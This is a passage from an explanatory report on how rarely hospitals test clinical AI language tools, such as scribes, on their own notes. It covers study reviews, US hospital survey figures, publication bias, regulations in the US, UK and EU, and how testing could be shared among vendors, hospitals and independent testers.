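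Hospitals that use the same product and guideline could also pool their results. If ten of them each found 14 true cases, the combined 140 would be enough to estimate an average sensitivity of 0.90 to within about five percentage points. A hospital where the system found only seven of its 14 cases would stand out clearly, but 14 cases are probably too few to identify a hospital where the true sensitivity was 0.80.

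## How often local testing is done, and what official guidance asks

Most published studies of medical LLMs do not use real patients' data, and very few test a system in use. Most US hospitals with predictive models say they check at least some of them on their own data, but published surveys don't show whether hospitals do the same for AI scribes and other generative tools. Official rules mostly call for hospitals to assess risks or monitor a system, without requiring them to measure its performance on their own notes.

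### What reviewers have counted

Unell and colleagues cite a review of 519 LLM studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Only 5% of the studies used real patient data. The most common task, used in 44.5% of them, was answering medical knowledge questions, such as those on licensing exams, and only four studies concerned clinical note-taking. The reviewers sorted most studies by title and abstract, with help from GPT-4, so they may have missed some that mentioned patient data only in the full text.

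A later review by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. About 23% used real patient data, 40% used simulated scenarios and 37% used exam-style tasks. The rise in real-data studies from 5% in the earlier review is not a reliable measure of change over time, because the two reviews had different inclusion rules. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies with real patient data were randomised trials.

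The review *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 45 of 187 studies tested LLMs on real patient data. Another 48 gave too little detail to tell, so the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

Testing on real data is also much less demanding than testing at the hospital that will use the system. A study of old discharge summaries from Boston uses real patient data, but it can't show how an LLM would perform in Leeds or Lyon. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found 11 eligible studies, none of which evaluated prospective clinical use. One of the 11 tested LLMs on clinical notes by having them extract patients' scores on tests of memory and thinking. People had made its reference standard by correcting GPT-4's output, which favoured GPT-4 over the other model tested.

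For older methods, the best count comes from a review by Kayira and colleagues of 226 studies of cancer notes. Of these, 161 took all their documents from one institution, but only 39 studies listed a single-institution corpus as a limitation, so at least three quarters of the 161 did not. The review's abstract describes the same 39 studies as reporting "restricted access to clinical notes", which is a slightly different problem, because a team can have easy access to its own hospital's notes and none to anyone else's.

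Many of the cancer studies also omitted information another hospital would need to judge whether the results might apply to it. Nearly half (110) did not describe the patients, and 150 did not clearly identify the types of note. Among studies that reported the number of test documents, the median was 300.

### How few UK systems reached the health service

In *A survey on clinical natural language processing in the United Kingdom*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined publicly funded research from 2007 to 2022. They found 94 projects with total funding of about £42 million and reviewed 107 of the resulting papers. Only six of the papers described systems that the National Health Service (NHS) had deployed or developed further.

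The 5.6% deployment rate makes the transfer from research to practice look worse than it was. More than half of the papers (58) used research literature instead of patient records, and 11 used social media, so many of these systems were never candidates for hospital use. Only 31 papers used health records. If all six deployed systems came from that group, about one in five of the group reached the NHS. The survey also started from research grants, so it would have missed products that hospitals bought from companies or built without a grant.

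All six systems linked words in the notes to large standard vocabularies, which made them useful for many diseases and departments. One, a text-analysis platform called CogStack, was running in more than five NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals). A classifier for one condition has fewer potential users, so the work of connecting it to a live record system is harder to justify.

Wu and colleagues give several reasons why so few systems got that far. Researchers usually test on small sets of notes, while a hospital needs software that can process its whole archive and new notes as they arrive. Accuracy tends to drop when the software has to assess a patient's full history instead of a single mention, and again as clinical practice changes. The software must also never slow down or crash the record system, and research projects rarely test for this.

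Access to notes was the main barrier. No UK hospital notes were openly available, and 21 of the 31 papers that used health records took them from a single mental health trust in south London. Many of the secure computing environments where researchers can work with patient data did not support basic programming tools such as Python. Even a team that wanted to test its system at a second trust would have struggled to.

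### How selective publication could distort the record

None of these reviews can count tests that nobody published, and the missing tests could bias the record in either direction.

Failures often go unreported. A hospital that drops a product after a three-month trial has little reason to write a paper, and its contract with the vendor may discourage publication. Developers who test their own system elsewhere may also lose interest in publishing when the results disappoint. If this were the only effect, published results would make systems look more reliable than they are.

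Researchers have more reason to publish a surprising failure than a result that matches the vendor's claims. The Epic sepsis model drew wide attention because its accuracy was far below the vendor's figures. Independent researchers may also choose to test systems they already suspect of being inaccurate.

Suppose 100 hospitals test a system and 30 of them find a large drop in accuracy:

| Share of failures published | Share of successes published | Published failures | Published successes | Apparent failure rate |
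|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| 40% | 10% | 12 | 7 | 63% |

The true failure rate is 30% in both cases. Nobody knows which row is closer to reality for clinical language systems, so the proportion of published tests that found a drop can't be used to estimate how often systems fail. Individual studies are still good evidence of particular failures and their causes. A public register in which hospitals record each test before they see the results would show how many tests go unpublished.

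### What hospitals report

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they ask hospitals directly and so can include testing that was never published. The first national US figures on local testing come from a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, which used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that about 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients. According to Healthcare Dive, these evaluations used the health systems' own data.

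The same survey ran again in 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, compare the two years for hospitals that used predictive models:

| Hospitals that evaluated their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, some or few models | 17% | 11% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
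| Bias, some or few models | 29% | 17% |
| After adoption, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |
| After adoption, some or few models | Not asked | 20% |

The share of hospitals that tested any model for accuracy rose only slightly, from 80% to 82%. The improvement came from hospitals testing more of their models. In 2024, respondents at another 15% of hospitals did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, which leaves about 3% that said it had not.

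Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report somewhat lower figures from the same 2024 survey. They found that 66% of hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 53% tested them for bias. They counted a wider group of users, including hospitals whose models were not connected to the record system, which may explain the difference. Of the hospitals they counted, 47% tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after adoption, while 33% did none of these for most of their models.

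These answers probably overstate how much careful testing takes place. One person answered for each hospital, and about half of hospitals did not respond in 2024. The published results do not show how many cases each hospital checked, who supplied the right answers or whether the model passed. A hospital that looked at 20 patients and one that labelled 2,000 could both answer yes.

The survey also accepted tests on data from the hospital's wider health system. All four ClinicLLM hospitals could therefore have answered yes after a single test on their combined data, even though the readmission model's accuracy was close to chance at one of them.

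In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive models, most often a dedicated committee (66%) or the heads of departments (60%). Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a financial model. The comparison works only if each group has its own task. If a committee assumes that the department has tested a model, and the department assumes the vendor has, there may be no one who has labelled any notes to test it on.

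### Why the surveys say little about language systems

These surveys asked about testing for predictive AI, such as models that estimate the risk of readmission or missing an appointment. Some of these models use clinical notes, as NYUTron does, but the results do not separate them from models that use only coded data. The survey's separate question about LLMs covered use but not local testing.

Meanwhile, hospitals have adopted generative tools quickly. In the next survey, from April to October 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Counting only tools built into the record system, generative AI use rose from 32% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

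Most of the generative uses in the survey involve clinical text:

| Use in 2025 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
| Suggesting billing codes from the record | 45% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Writing discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Summarising the record for a nursing handover | 33% |
| Summarising the record when a patient moves between care settings | 26% |

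Richwine and colleagues give no figures on how many hospitals tested language-processing tools. The results for predictive models are a poor substitute because those models are easier to test. Their output can often be scored against later events, such as whether the patient came back within 30 days, while a drafted note has to be compared with the recording by a person, which takes longer and needs more judgement.

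Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that were already using generative AI in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that carried out all three kinds of check on their predictive models were about 12 percentage points less likely to be early users than those that did only one, possibly because they were more cautious. However, hospitals that did none of the checks were also less likely to be early users than those that did one, so less testing did not consistently go with earlier adoption. Early use was more strongly associated with the supplier. Hospitals that used predictive models from their record-system vendor were 22 percentage points more likely to be early users than those that relied on other sources.

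### What official rules ask

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that legally counts as a medical device, and a 2024 federal health-IT rule sets disclosure requirements for certified record software. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. NHS England published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024.

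| Rule or guidance | Who has to act | Accuracy test on local notes | Language tools outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Manufacturer | Not required of the hospital | Administrative tools and some decision support for clinicians |
| US health-IT rule | Developer of certified record software | Not required; the developer discloses its own testing | Tools from other companies, and those that don't support decisions |
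| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Hospital | Advised | None by type, but the guidance is voluntary |
| NHS England | Supplier and adopting organisation | Safety assessment required, with no fixed accuracy test | Everything except AI scribes |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deploying organisation | Monitoring required, with no separate accuracy test | Tools that are not classed as high-risk |

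US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The law also excludes software for billing and other administration. The FDA would probably never review a program that finds falls for a safety team or fills in a research registry. When a product counts as a device, the manufacturer has to supply the evidence, and the hospital that buys it doesn't have to repeat the testing.

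The 2024 health-IT rule requires developers of certified record systems to let users see how they built and tested the predictive tools they supply, including any results on outside data. This information would help a hospital choose what to test, but the rule doesn't require the hospital to act on it. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

The Joint Commission's guidance comes closest to recommending local testing. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether the test patients resembled their own, then to monitor the tool after adoption. Tools that influence decisions about care deserve the most attention. Because the guidance is voluntary, a small hospital can decide it lacks the staff for this work and still buy the tool.

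In England, two national standards divide responsibility for safety between the supplier and the organisation that adopts a system. The adopting organisation must have a suitably qualified clinician oversee an assessment that lists what could go wrong, such as a draft that omits an allergy, and how staff will prevent harm. A good assessment could include an audit of local consultations. But NHS England's scribe guidance does not set a number of consultations or a pass mark, so two trusts could both comply after very different amounts of testing. The safety standards also apply to many health software tools that the scribe guidance does not cover.

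The EU AI Act puts most testing duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. Providers of high-risk systems must use suitable data, taking into account where the system will operate, and declare the system's accuracy. A hospital that deploys such a system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and report serious problems. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hospital could hardly judge this without examining its own notes, but the Act does not require it to label any of them.

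High-risk systems include medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and software that triages emergency patients or classifies emergency calls. This would cover software like Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts, but might not cover a scribe that only drafts a record for a clinician to check. Under the original timetable, the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage and from August 2027 for medical devices. The European Commission proposed later dates in November 2025.

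### Vendors, hospitals or shared testers

One argument for making vendors responsible for testing is that they control the product, know when the model changes, and can test it once for all their customers. In 2024, 80% of US hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record-system vendor. Everson and colleagues argue that this reliance, together with incomplete local testing, makes it more important for developers to ensure that their products are safe and effective while hospitals build their own capacity.

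A vendor also has an interest in a good result and may choose customers whose notes suit the product. Even an honest vendor can't know every quirk in a hospital's notes and data feeds.

Hospitals can find such problems, only they can see what staff do with the output, and they are responsible for the patients. But a duty to test would be hardest on the hospitals with the fewest staff. A large hospital group could spread the 278 hours of reading in the falls example over many sites, while a 25-bed hospital would have to do most of them itself. The small hospital might then give up a useful product or complete the paperwork without a meaningful test.

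Nong told McDill that policymakers should ensure that every hospital can evaluate the models it uses. The study recommends financial incentives, technical support and more oversight, which is more realistic than requiring hospitals to evaluate models without funding.

When one agency tests AI scribes, it can save many clinics from repeating the work. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, assessed 20 scribes and found that every one produced some incorrect medical information, including invented details and incomplete notes. The C.D. Howe Institute's *AI Scribes Demonstrate Healthcare AI's Potential, but Fragmentation Risks Canada's Commercialization Opportunity* (2026) describes this result, along with a national programme that offered free scribe licences to primary care clinicians. More than 10,000 registered within two weeks, and their clinics could all use a single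 agency's assessment.

The Ontario finding of "some incorrect information" would apply to almost any scribe, because even one with a 1% error rate would almost certainly make a mistake in 500 statements. A shared tester therefore needs to publish each product's rate of serious errors and omissions, with all products tested on the same consultations. It also needs to describe those consultations so that buyers can judge how similar they are to their own, since a scribe may do worse with other accents, languages or specialties.

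Vendors, shared testers and hospitals can divide responsibility for testing according to what each can see. The vendor can supply external results and report changes, a shared tester can compare products, and the hospital can check a sample of its own notes for large local failures. The hospital can also ask the vendor to pay for the labelling, as long as the hospital or an independent tester chooses the notes and scores the answers.
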